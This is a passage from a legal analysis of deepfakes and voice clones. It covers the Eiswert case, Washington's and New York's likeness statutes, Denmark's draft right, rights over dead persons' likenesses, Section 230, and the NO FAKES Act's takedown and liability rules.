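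On 7 January 2025, ten days before the first anniversary of the recording, Eiswert sued the school system and Darien. Maryland allows one year to sue for libel or slander. According to The Baltimore Banner, he alleged that the school system had refused to correct the record and had negligently vetted its staff. The newspaper had found at least 29 false claims in Darien's job applications. The parties settled, and the school system said it could not share the terms.

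The school system was a more useful defendant for Eiswert than Darien. A judgment against Darien alone might have been worth little, since he has pleaded guilty in an unrelated federal case that carries at least 15 years in prison. Unlike Eiswert, most private victims have no employer to sue.

### What Washington's law would have changed

Eiswert would have had a likeness claim under Washington's amended statute, which covers deceptive clones of anyone. IP & Media Law Updates notes that likeness laws in California and New York largely don't cover non-commercial uses.

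The most important change for private people in Washington is in damages. Before 2026, a private person who won a publicity case could expect only the minimum award, because the statute based damages on market loss. A private plaintiff can now also claim for humiliation, threats and damage to reputation, as well as legal fees. In American defamation and false light cases, plaintiffs must normally pay their own legal fees even if they win.

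The statute could also help the child whose cloned voice deceived a parent in the ransom call, if a court decides that it covers private phone calls, but it would not return the parent's money. Mia would have a claim over the group-chat video without proving that thirty people count as "the public".

These gains would be larger in Florida or Texas, where a private victim can't sue for false light. In Maryland, a similar law would mainly have saved the principal money and spared him the argument over whether he was a public official, unless judges added the same requirement to protect free speech.

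Preminger and Kugler offer a reason to protect people's voices outside commerce. They write that a realistic deepfake can "hijack" the record of what a person has said and done. Their example is a clone of Taylor Swift advertising rifles, which she has spoken against. But Swift can answer a fake in front of millions of people, and her views are on record. A principal accused over remarks allegedly made in private has no comparable audience or public record to rely on.

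Public opinion broadly supports Washington's focus on deception. For *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace ran three studies, the main one with a representative sample of American adults. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for people who make pornographic deepfakes without consent, and labeling the video as fictional didn't make it seem less wrong. They judged other deepfakes much less harshly if the video was labeled as fictional or didn't show something discreditable, such as illegal drug use.

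Eiswert's recording had no label and attributed disgraceful remarks to him, so it is the kind of non-sexual fake that respondents condemned most. The results give less support to the NO FAKES Act's rule that a label is no defence. But the surveys predate today's cloning tools, and people who now encounter convincing clones of their own relatives may have become stricter.

### The accidental double

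If the NO FAKES Act had been law, Eiswert would have had a claim worth at least $5,000, plus his legal fees if he won, because the right it creates does not depend on fame. But the U.S. Senate's reported text contains a defence, absent from the bill as introduced, that leaves unknown people worse off than famous ones.

Under this defence, a person or company is not liable for publishing a replica if its resemblance to a real individual is "purely coincidental" and either the individual has not achieved public recognition or their voice or likeness has no commercial value. Celebrities usually have both public recognition and a commercially valuable voice or likeness, so the defence usually does not apply to replicas of them. Eiswert became widely recognised in January 2024, but his voice still had no commercial value, so a defendant could use the defence against him if the resemblance were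 accidental. It would not have protected anyone who copied his voice deliberately.

The defence matters for synthetic voices and faces that were not meant to copy a particular person. A company might generate a voice called "Marcus" for commercials that happens to sound exactly like both a famous actor and Joe, a bus driver in Dayton. Once the actor's lawyer writes to the company, it knows that it is using an unauthorised replica and is liable to the actor if it carries on, even though it never copied him. If Joe writes, the company can keep using the voice and rely on the defence.

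Joe's best answer would be that the resemblance wasn't purely coincidental, because the company had trained its model on videos he had posted online. The bill doesn't specify who has to prove whether the resemblance was coincidental. Defendants normally have to prove their own defences, which would help Joe, since the company knows what it trained the model on and he doesn't. If a judge put the burden on Joe, he would probably need a lawsuit just to find out whether he had a case. The bill does stop the company from using a standard disclaimer, like those at the end of many films, as evidence of coincidence.

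There is a good argument for some defence of this kind. A developer can compare a new voice with those of a few thousand well-known people, but not with everyone in the country. If everyone who happened to resemble a synthetic face could have it withdrawn, nobody could safely publish one. Unlike Joe's double, a famous person's double also leads the public to think that person has endorsed the product.

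The condition about commercial value is harder to justify. Someone who is publicly recognised but has nothing to sell, such as a crime victim interviewed on the national news, can be badly harmed if a face like theirs appears in an advertisement, and the developer could have recognised the resemblance. The condition also brings back the rule that an identity must have a market value, which the bill otherwise abandons. Congress could limit the defence to people without public recognition with little loss.

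### Denmark's right for everyone

Denmark's government has proposed a right that doesn't depend on fame. Its *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would prohibit publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's physical characteristics, such as their appearance or voice, without that person's consent. The protection would cover every natural person, including foreigners, and last until 50 years after their death (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A separate provision would protect performers and artists against imitations of their performances.

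The rule applies even if the imitation is not deceptive, unlike Washington's, and even if the maker gains nothing. Caricature, satire, parody and criticism of people in power are exempt, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger another person's rights or essential interests. The draft's explanatory notes list life, health, private life, reputation and property as examples of those rights and interests. Eiswert's recording would clearly be unlawful under this rule, and so would Mia's video if posting it in a group chat counted as making it available to the public.

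Danish law already protects private people better than most American states do. Under the Criminal Code, someone who uses another person's name or picture to impersonate them improperly, or to manipulate their appearance, can face a fine or up to six months in prison. The victim usually has to bring the prosecution, but public prosecutors may sometimes do so at the victim's request. Denmark's marketing law covers only commercial uses, much like the American right of publicity.

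The new right is mainly a way to get imitations taken down. According to the draft's notes, its primary purpose is to activate the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content that people report. The *Draft act* adds the performers' provision to the Copyright Act's rule on compensation, but adds the general provision only to the rule on court orders, which would include orders to remove an imitation. A private person who wanted money would therefore have to rely on other Danish law. This is nearly the reverse of Miller's position in California, where the ordinary claimant is entitled to $750.

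Some critics, including the Dutch copyright professor Bernt Hugenholtz, support the aim of the Danish plan but think copyright is the wrong legal framework for it. *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, from the Danish parliament (Folketinget), records a question to the culture minister about why a law against sharing imitations should belong to a field that traditionally promotes sharing through licences and payment. The American debate over the NO FAKES Act has the same difficulty, since people can sign away a right that they can license. France has avoided it by using criminal law. According to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes*, the French code covers distributing AI-generated images or words of a person without consent, unless it is obvious or stated that they are artificial.

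Nine Danish parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, but the draft missed its intended start date of 1 July 2026. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), and hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year. It still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). The bill keeps the exemption for satire and its limit on dangerous misinformation, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

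Stampe's own examples were about politicians. Someone had turned her profile picture into a video in which she seemed to speak, and she told B.T. that this felt intrusive even if the clip was labelled as satire. She also mentioned Karsten Hønge, a member of parliament whose likeness had appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. She accepted that the line between satire and abuse would be hard to draw and said the courts would have to draw it.

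An American legislature could not simply copy this rule, because a ban on realistic imitations that deceive nobody would face the objections already made to Washington's law and be harder to defend against them.

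## Who controls the voice and face of the dead?

Denmark's draft law would protect a person's face and voice until 50 years after death. In the United States, most claims available to a living victim end at death. Courts treat reputation as belonging only to the living, so in nearly every state nobody can sue over a lie published about someone already dead. Heirs also can't sue for false light or emotional distress on the dead person's behalf, because those claims compensate a person's own feelings.

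If the schoolteacher whose colleague fakes a racist rant had died a month before the recording appeared, the teacher's children would find it harder to disprove, because the one person who could deny the remarks would be gone. They would also have no defamation claim. Relatives have occasionally won claims of their own. In *Reid v. Pierce County* (1998), Washington's Supreme Court let families sue after county employees had taken photographs of their dead relatives' bodies. But those photographs were real, and a court would have to go further to give relatives a claim over an invented recording.

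Heirs can inherit the right of publicity because it is a kind of property, though courts at first disagreed about this. Elvis Presley died in 1977, and three years later the Sixth Circuit held that his right of publicity had died with him, so a Memphis foundation could give pewter statuettes of him to its donors. In 1982, in a case about plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr., Georgia's Supreme Court held that King's heirs had inherited the right even though he had never sold his likeness. It reasoned that the law would otherwise penalise people who refuse to profit from their fame.

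Tennessee's legislature created an inheritable right in 1984, and a state appeals court later also recognised one in common law. *The Wonder of Two*, a law-review essay on Presley's influence, points out that plaintiffs there have two separate ways to sue.

### How long the right lasts

| State | Whom the right protects after death | Term | Must the person have lived there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Performers, and others whose identity has commercial value | 40 years | Yes |
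| California | People whose identity has commercial value | 70 years | Not in the statute, but courts apply the law of the person's home state |
| Tennessee | Everyone | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use | The statute has no rule |
| Indiana | People whose identity has commercial value | 100 years | No, but the violation must occur in Indiana |
| Washington | Everyone, with a longer term for people whose identity has commercial value | 10 or 75 years | No |
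| Wisconsin | Nobody, under its privacy statute | None | Not applicable |

Wisconsin's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, covers the name or picture of "any living person". The California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) both cover people whose identity became valuable because of their death, such as the victim of a notorious murder. The teacher would still have no protection in either state. New York's right applies only to people who died on or after 29 May 2021, while California's is retroactive.

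Tennessee would protect the teacher for only about twelve years after death, while a singer whose albums stay on sale may keep protection forever. The Right of Publicity Roadmap, a website run by the law professor Jennifer Rothman, concludes that a Tennessee right could last indefinitely if commercial use continues. Its *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), which marks the 2024 changes on the older statute, shows that a recording still on sale counts as commercial use.

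A Tennessee bill to extend the first period from 10 years to 100 died in April 2026, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB2655* (2026). MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) reports that several other states have considered terms of up to 100 years.

### The domicile rule

Courts usually apply the law of a dead person's domicile, their legal permanent home, to decide whether the right exists. New York's statute includes this rule. California's doesn't, but the Ninth Circuit applied it in *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002), a case about souvenirs of Diana, Princess of Wales. Her representatives lost because British law recognised no such right.

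Marilyn Monroe's estate lost under the same rule. She died at her Los Angeles house in August 1962 but had kept an apartment and staff in New York throughout her last months, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Greene Archives v. Marilyn Monroe* (2012). Her executor had treated her as a New Yorker, which spared the estate California inheritance tax. But New York had no right of publicity for the dead at the time. After a trial judge ruled against the estate, California's legislature passed a bill in 2007 meant to undo the ruling, Courthouse News reports. To benefit, the estate had to argue that Monroe had been a Californian. Judge Kim Wardlaw rejected that argument because the estate had maintained for forty years that she was a New Yorker.

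General Motors put Albert Einstein's head on a muscular body in a car advertisement. In the lawsuit that followed, both sides accepted that the law of New Jersey, where he died in 1955, applied, according to Manatt's *Albert Einstein, Marilyn Monroe, and the Right of Publicity*. A federal judge in California predicted that New Jersey would end the right of publicity at most 50 years after death, so the company had done nothing unlawful.

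The domicile rule at least gives a publisher one law to check for each dead person, wherever the work is sold. Its weakness is that the outcome depends on where the person was domiciled at death, regardless of how their face was used.

Washington rejected the rule because of Jimi Hendrix. He was born in Seattle but was legally a New Yorker when he died in 1970, so judges had held that his heirs inherited no publicity right. In 2008 the legislature extended its publicity rights statute to people regardless of where they had lived. Experience Hendrix, the family company, was then in a dispute with Andrew Pitsicalis, who sold and licensed Hendrix merchandise. Courthouse News reports that Pitsicalis was in business with Jimi's brother Leon, while their sister Janie controlled Experience Hendrix.

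Pitsicalis asked the court to declare that the company had no publicity rights, and the trial judge agreed that applying Washington's law to a New Yorker was unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Experience Hendrix v. Hendrixlicensing.com* (2014) because the Constitution lets a state apply its own law if it has significant contacts with the dispute, and this one concerned sales in Washington. midpage's *Experience Hendrix L.L.C. v. Hendrixlicensing.com Ltd* shows that the jury awarded more than $1.7 million for trademark infringement and unfair trade practices, and that the appeals court sent the award back for a new trial. Because of what it covered, the award does not indicate the value of a dead musician's likeness.

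The judges limited their ruling to "narrow, non-speculative circumstances", so it doesn't settle whether Washington can regulate a clone on a website that people everywhere can visit. A New York filmmaker who recreates a dead Floridian may face less risk than IP & Media Law Updates suggests, because Washington's statute has long exempted films, as Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Washington* explains. The 2026 amendment did not change the section on exemptions, but a court must still decide whether the exemptions cover forged likenesses.

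The text of that amendment, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026), also counts a use as an infringement only if it is on goods, in advertising or for fund-raising, though the use does not have to make a profit. This is narrower than the blog's statement that the law covers non-commercial speech generally, so a claim over a fake rant that someone simply posts online may fail, whether the teacher is living or dead.

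Indiana's 100-year right also applies to people who lived elsewhere, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Indiana*. A company claiming the rights of the bank robber John Dillinger, who died in 1934, sued Electronic Arts under the law over a "Modern Dillinger" gun in its *Godfather* games, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit recounts. The judge ruled in 2011 that the statute did not cover people who had died before it took effect in 1994. The legislature then rewrote it to include them, so it protects Dillinger's name until 2034.

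### Dead performers in new films and songs

Until recently, even the longest of these terms did little to stop a studio from casting a dead actor. California's law exempted films, recordings and other entertainment, so heirs could control the use of a likeness on mugs and in advertisements but not in a new performance. AB 1836, signed in September 2024, removed much of that exemption for digital replicas. Anyone who produces, distributes or makes available a replica of a dead personality in an expressive film or sound recording without the heirs' consent owes $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater.

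AB 1836 has exceptions similar to those in the NO FAKES Act, but it does not require satire to be "bona fide" or consistent with the public interest. Heirs cannot recover damages for uses that occurred before they registered their claim with the state. If several relatives share the right, those who own more than half of it decide.

In its *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), CCIA asked legislators, on behalf of the technology industry, to limit liability to harmful uses and to distinguish AI developers from the people who deploy and use their systems. The objection has some force, because AB 1836 can make distributors liable even if they did not know the replica was unauthorised. The legislature also kept an older clause that limits liability to uses on products or in advertising. A defendant could argue that this clause still protects films, though a judge would probably reject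 a reading that made the new rule pointless.

New York created a right over replicas of dead performers in 2020, but it was easy to avoid. A replica had to be realistic enough for a reasonable observer to take it for the performer's own work. The right covered only replicas used in a live musical performance or to play a fictional character in a scripted work, and only if the public was likely to think the heirs had approved. A disclaimer in the credits was a complete defence.

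The amendment signed on 11 December 2025 removed the disclaimer defence and both tests of deception. The definition of a replica now closely matches the one in the NO FAKES Act, and the right covers audiovisual works and sound recordings in general. To be liable, the defendant must know that the replica is unauthorised. *New York State of Mind*, by the law firm DWT, explains that a producer may still use a replica to play the dead star in a docudrama, but needs consent to cast it in a fictional role for which the star would have been paid when alive.

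New York's replica right for the dead covers only people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. It does not cover athletes or preachers, though the state's older rule on merchandise and advertising may.

Under the NO FAKES Act, heirs could renew their initial ten-year right for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death. For each renewal, they would have to prove authorised public use of the voice or likeness during the last two years of the term and swear to that use in a notice to the Copyright Office, which would publish a directory of renewed rights. Under the U.S. Senate's reported text, a film or recording still on sale counts as use, as it does in Tennessee. The text also covers people who are already dead. Heirs of those who died at least ten years before enactment would have 90 days after the law took effect to register.

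The bill's limits on selling, licensing and seizing the right apply only while the person is alive. After that, heirs may sell it, license it for any period, or lose it "by operation of law".

### The Carlin estate and *Dudesy*

George Carlin, a stand-up comedian who mocked politicians and religion, died in June 2008. In January 2024 the podcast *Dudesy* released an hour-long special on YouTube called *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*. The podcast's hosts were the comedian Will Sasso, the writer Chad Kultgen and a supposed AI named Dudesy. The special opened with a message that Dudesy had studied Carlin's work and was impersonating him, and that the audience would not be hearing Carlin himself. A voice very like Carlin's then joked about mass shootings, social class and AI.

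Carlin's daughter Kelly condemned the special, and on 25 January the estate sued in federal court in Los Angeles. It argued that the makers had infringed copyright by feeding decades of Carlin's routines to an AI and had violated his publicity rights. A spokeswoman for Sasso then told *The New York Times* that Dudesy was a fictional character and that Kultgen had written the whole special.

That account, if true, undermined the copyright claim, because a person may write jokes in another comedian's style. The publicity claim also had a weakness, because California's statute still exempted entertainment. The estate would have had to persuade a judge that the special was in effect an advertisement for the podcast, or that the common law gave the estate broader rights than the statute did.

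The two sides settled in early April. Sasso and Kultgen agreed to take the special down permanently and never to use Carlin's voice, image or likeness again without the estate's approval. The parties kept the other terms private. The estate got what it most wanted within ten weeks, but no judge ruled on whether the special was unlawful, and the agreement does not bind anyone else.

Today's statutes might treat the Carlin special differently in New York and California. New York exempts a representation of a dead performer "as themself", with some fictionalisation, so the special would probably be lawful there. California allows such a portrayal only in a documentary or in a historical or biographical manner, and a new comedy routine is neither. The makers' better defence in California would be satire. Their jokes satirised American society, not Carlin, and AB 1836 doesn't specify whether satire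 has to be about the person imitated. If a human impressionist had supplied the voice, they could also argue that a replica must be "computer-generated".

### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. The app required a living person's consent before other users could put them in a video, but it let users depict historical figures freely. People soon made realistic clips of Martin Luther King Jr., including some of him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King publicly asked them to stop. Zelda Williams had just made a similar appeal about videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams.

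In a joint statement with King's estate on 16 October, OpenAI acknowledged that it had allowed disrespectful depictions of King, and it paused all videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards. It recognised strong free-speech interests in portraying historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. Representatives of other dead people could ask OpenAI to exclude them too.

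The estate got a quick result without suing, but its legal position was less secure than that suggests. King lived in Atlanta, so under the domicile rule a court would apply Georgia law even if someone published the clip in California. Georgia's 1982 decision protects his heirs against people who sell busts, but it barely addressed users who post insulting videos for free, and Georgia has no statute that fills the gap. A claim against OpenAI would have been more plausible because it runs a commercial service, but the company would have raised its own free-speech defence.

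The agreement set a policy for one company, and that company can change it. It also made families responsible for finding out about the videos and objecting. The family of someone who became briefly known through a crime or an accident may not have the lawyers and famous name that King's estate has.

### The argument over long terms

Heirs do not always want what the dead person would have wanted. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate licensed a recording of one of his sermons for a truck commercial during the 2018 Super Bowl, although in that sermon he had criticised advertisers for persuading people to buy cars they could not afford. Heirs also disagree with each other, as Jimi Hendrix's brother and sister did. After two or three generations, the owner of the rights may be a company that never knew the person, like the one that sued over Dillinger.

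An AI clone makes this problem worse because it lets heirs supply new words. Christopher Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing in 2025, the court watched an AI version of Pelkey forgive his killer, reading a script that Pelkey's sister had written. She believed it was what her brother would have said, and nobody presented it as a real recording. A right that lets heirs authorise such clones protects the dead only as far as the heirs understand and respect them.

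Estate taxes can push heirs to sell the rights to a dead person's likeness. US tax authorities treat publicity rights as part of a taxable estate. They valued Michael Jackson's name and likeness at about $161 million, which the Tax Court reduced to about $4 million in 2021. An estate that chose not to sell a celebrity's likeness might still owe tax on what the likeness could have earned.

Long terms also burden people who write about the past. In *No owning history*, Maurer asks whether the producers of a film about Tony Kiritsis, who took a hostage in Indianapolis in 1977, might have to pay his estate. Indiana exempts films, so the answer there is probably no. But for replicas, AB 1836 and New York's amendment replace that kind of general exemption with a list of exempt uses. A filmmaker who wants a cloned historical figure in an invented story must fit one of those uses or find the heirs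 to get permission, perhaps 60 years after the death. The usual economic reason for publicity rights is weak at that distance, because few performers work harder today for income their great-grandchildren might receive.

The best argument for a long term is that it protects living actors' jobs. If dead stars became free to copy after ten years, a studio could cast them instead of paying living actors. Copyright gives authors' heirs 70 years, and it is not obvious why a novelist's family should have so much longer than an actor's. A long term also protects the wishes people recorded before they died. Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left instructions that nobody should exploit his image for 25 years after his death, but a ten-year right would have expired in 2024.

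Families also have a non-financial interest in how a dead relative's likeness is used. A ten-year-old whose mother dies will be only twenty when a ten-year right expires, and no other claim will then stop someone from circulating a realistic video of the mother. This interest weakens as the people who knew her die.

These arguments support different rules. The argument about work justifies a long term of protection against new performances in fictional roles, roughly what New York now prohibits, but not control over biography, satire or a museum exhibit. The argument about families supports a right to refuse for about as long as the dead person's children live.

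The NO FAKES Act's renewal rule serves the second purpose poorly. Parents who allow no public use of a dead child's face could lose the right after ten years, while an estate that sells holograms could keep it for 70. Williams's heirs could keep the right only because his films are still on sale. Congress could fix this by letting heirs renew with a sworn statement that they, or the dead person, chose to refuse all uses.

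### A dead politician in a campaign

Most election deepfake laws do not protect dead politicians, who are neither candidates nor officials. Minnesota's ban may be broader because its definition of a deepfake refers to any individual. Under that ban, prosecutors must prove intent to injure a candidate or influence an election.

AI clones of dead leaders have already appeared in politics abroad. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, a senior member of the Golkar party posted an AI video of Suharto, the former dictator who died in 2008, urging people to vote for Golkar's candidates. In India, the DMK party showed an AI version of its late leader M. Karunanidhi praising his son's government. If an American advertisement had a cloned Ronald Reagan endorse a Senate candidate and named no living opponent, few election laws would apply, no matter how many voters believed it.

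Likeness rights also have a gap here. California and New York both exempt uses in connection with "any political campaign", and California's exemption also covers AB 1836's rule on replicas. Heirs in those states could not use these statutes to stop the advertisement. Washington exempts campaigns only if there is no false endorsement, so Reagan's heirs would have a claim if the campaign used the clone to raise money.

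Neither Tennessee's statute nor the NO FAKES Act exempts campaigns. The NO FAKES Act has an exclusion for biographical works, but it would not cover a clip that gave the false impression of being a genuine recording. Under either law, however, the heirs decide how the dead person's voice and face are used, so they can authorise a fake endorsement of a candidate they support, and the voters it deceives have no claim.

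## Can a victim get a clone removed, and who is liable?

Heirs and living people with a claim over a clone usually want it removed from the internet before they want money. The person who made it may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so the victim's best hope is often the platform that hosts it. Likeness rights offer a better legal route to removal than election deepfake laws because Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property. Federal courts disagree about how far the exception reaches.

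### Why platforms are hard to sue

Under Section 230, courts may not treat a "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else supplied. Defamation and false light both require publication, so neither works against a platform that merely hosts a fake. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court held that people who repost what others wrote are also protected as "users". Section 230 would probably protect the strangers who shared the fake recording of Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal.

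A victim who wins a case against the author may still not get the material removed. In *Hassell v. Bird*, a lawyer won a default judgment against a former client over Yelp reviews, and the trial judge ordered Yelp to delete them. California's Supreme Court reversed the order against Yelp in 2018, with the lead opinion relying on Section 230. Many platforms honour such orders voluntarily, but victims cannot count on it.

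### The intellectual property exception

Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". The right of publicity exists only in state law, so a victim relying on this exception has to show that it covers state law and that the right counts as intellectual property.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's intellectual property exception covers only federal law. Perfect 10, which published pictures of nude models, had sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites using stolen copies. One of its claims relied on the models' publicity rights. *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Publicity Rights Claims* (2021), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judges thought internet services could not manage so many differing state laws. In the western states, a publicity claim over a user's post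 therefore generally fails against the platform.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed fourteen years later. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, learned in 2018 that a photograph of her in a convenience store, taken without her knowledge, was circulating online. A dating service used it in a Facebook advertisement inviting people to meet single women nearby. She sued Facebook, Reddit and Imgur under Pennsylvania's right of publicity. The claims against Reddit and Imgur failed because the court had no jurisdiction over them.

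Judge Thomas Hardiman's opinion in the Third Circuit's *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) let the claim against Facebook proceed. He reasoned that "any law" does not naturally mean "any federal law", and that Congress knew how to draw the distinction because other parts of the same subsection mention state or federal law explicitly. Facebook argued that varying state rights would undermine the free market that Section 230 was meant to protect, but Hardiman replied that markets depend on property rights, most of which come from state law. He also noted that the First Circuit had applied the exception to a Florida trademark claim in 2007, and that Facebook had no evidence that this had caused disorder.

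Judge Robert Cowen dissented and sided with the Ninth Circuit. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Third Circuit Holds that Newscaster’s Right of Publicity Claim can Proceed*, the majority left open whether other states' publicity laws count as intellectual property and whether the exception helps people whose identity has no established market value. Hepp makes her living partly from her public image, while Eiswert's claim would look much more like a privacy claim than a property claim.

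In *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre USA* (2023), a model sued online retailers that displayed her picture with a skincare product. A federal judge in New York held that sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law protect privacy, so Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims did not apply. Helen, the Albany narrator, could still sue the company that cloned her voice, because it made the clone itself. She would have more trouble suing a website where one of the company's customers posted a clip.

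Hardiman's reading fits the words of the exception better, though the Ninth Circuit's worry about fifty different rules is serious, and the Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. A more recent Ninth Circuit decision helps plaintiffs indirectly. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026) dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a trial judge's refusal to grant it Section 230 protection from some of California's claims. A platform that loses that argument early will usually have to keep defending the case before it can appeal, which gives it a reason to settle.

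### AB 2655: an order to remove election deepfakes

California tried to make platforms remove election deepfakes through AB 2655, the companion to the law that Judge Mendez struck down on free-speech grounds. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms' duties under AB 2655 on behalf of X Corp, which opposed them.

The law applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to let residents report deceptive election media, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove a prohibited fake within 72 hours. The removal duty covered the 120 days before an election and, for some content, the 60 days after it. Outside those periods, they had to add a label. Platforms also had to remove "substantially similar" copies of anything they had already removed.

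Candidates, elected officials and election officials could sue a platform if they disagreed with its response, and so could the state's prosecutors. They could seek only court orders, not damages. Nobody could sue under the law over a wrongful removal, so a platform worried about lawsuits had an incentive to delete.

Legislative staff warned that platforms would need to know who was running in every local race and whether each candidate had said the words in a clip. X carries about 170 billion posts a year. A state Senate committee also predicted a challenge under Section 230.

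Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that no part of AB 2655 could survive Section 230 (Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025)). His written judgment, the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), relied only on Section 230 and did not decide the First Amendment claims. Its ban on state enforcement covers only X and Rumble, a video site.

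On appeal, California argues that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers because it gives them no choice about what to remove. X replies that Section 230 forbids taking that choice away. X has the stronger position because the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly treated a duty to remove users' posts as a duty imposed on a publisher.

A state could not easily repair AB 2655 by rewriting it as a likeness right for candidates, because in the Ninth Circuit, Section 230's intellectual property exception does not cover state law. The NO FAKES Act would avoid this problem, since it would be federal law and its text classifies it as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230. Its claims would therefore apply to platforms in California as well as Pennsylvania.

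### The removal procedure in the NO FAKES Act

Suppose the bill is law, and Ruth, the candidate for mayor, finds the cloned confession on a video-sharing site six weeks before polling day.

The victim first sends a written notice to the agent that the site must register with the Copyright Office. She identifies herself and the clip, gives her contact details, and signs on paper or electronically. She must also state her good-faith belief that the clip is an unauthorised replica and that none of the bill's free-speech exclusions applies. She doesn't have to swear to any of this. A representative who sends the notice for her must swear only to having the authority to act.

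The site must then remove the clip "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no deadline in hours, unlike AB 2655 or the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images. The site must take reasonable steps to notify Ruth and the person who posted the clip.

Next, the site has to create a digital fingerprint of the clip, a code calculated from the file, and remove later uploads that match. The reported U.S. Senate text lets the site choose the method, as long as it is "effectively certain" not to confuse two different pieces of material. A simple hash is permitted, but it changes completely if someone trims a second from the video, so Ruth may have to report each altered version. She must also report copies that were already on the site, because the duty covers only those that users upload after the site has processed her notice. AB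 2655's rule on similar copies would have caught more of them, and probably more lawful clips as well.

A poster who objects can send a counter-notice, which must briefly explain why the removal was a mistake, for example because the clip is satire. The poster has to state this under penalty of perjury, sign in front of a notary, provide an address and accept the authority of a federal court. The site sends Ruth a copy and may restore the clip after at least 14 days, unless she sues. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, writes that the content is restored if nobody sues in that time, but the bill only protects a platform that "opts to" restore it.

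If the poster is anonymous, Ruth can ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena to identify them. She files her notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration that she will use the information only to protect her rights under the bill. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena, and the site must hand over whatever it has that identifies the poster. No judge first considers whether the clip was lawful. In *The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025), the technology trade group CCIA warns that this could expose critics to retaliation. That danger is real for someone who mocks a powerful person, but without the subpoena Ruth would not know whom to sue.

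### What each defendant would owe

The table shows the fixed sum each kind of defendant would owe for publishing a replica, unless Ruth's losses plus the defendant's profits come to more.

| Defendant | When it is liable | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|
| An individual who posts the clone | They know it is unauthorised, or avoid finding out | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | It knows or avoids finding out | $25,000 per work |
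| A platform that tries in good faith to comply | It receives a valid notice but does not remove the clip as required | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that makes no such effort | The same | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
| A platform that removes the clip and meets the other conditions | Not liable | Nothing |

A platform in the fourth row would reach the ceiling after 150 displays, which a popular clip can get in minutes. Courts would presume that a user-upload site had made no good-faith effort if it failed to register an agent within 90 days. A platform that complies owes Ruth nothing, even if a million people watched the clip before she reported it, so she can recover money only from the poster.

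### Who answers for the cloning tool?

People who make clones usually rely on someone else's software. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act both make some suppliers liable, but neither covers every tool that can copy a voice.

In Tennessee, a toolmaker's liability depends on the tool's primary purpose or function. A website that sells ready-made voice models of named country singers without their permission would almost certainly fail this test. A general text-to-speech service that clones any recording a customer uploads is harder to classify. Its supplier would argue that customers use it to clone their own voices, and a singer whose voice was cloned would dispute how many of them do.

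The federal bill's test covers only tools aimed at "specifically identified" people. Supplying any other tool does not make a company liable, directly or indirectly, for the replicas its customers publish. If someone faked Ruth's confession with an ordinary voice-cloning app, Ruth could not sue the app's maker under the bill just because the app made the fake possible.

The bill's protection for suppliers of cloning tools resembles the way the law treats photocopiers, and without it few companies could offer dubbing software or synthetic voices for people who have lost their own. But it also lets a supplier skip simple safeguards, such as checking that customers have permission to clone a voice, without becoming liable under the bill for what those customers publish. Congress could make the protection depend on such checks.

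Victims could also use the notice procedure against cloning tools. If an app store had joined the scheme by registering an agent, Ruth could ask it to remove an app built to imitate her. A site whose main function is distributing unlawful cloning tools would not count as an online service, so it could not escape liability by answering notices. The fixed sum for a tool is $5,000 from an individual and $25,000 from an ordinary company for each product, not for each clone.

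Section 230 is unlikely to protect suppliers in these cases, because it does not cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the material, and a service that generates a singer's voice has arguably helped to create the recording. Courts have not yet decided how this applies to generative AI in general.

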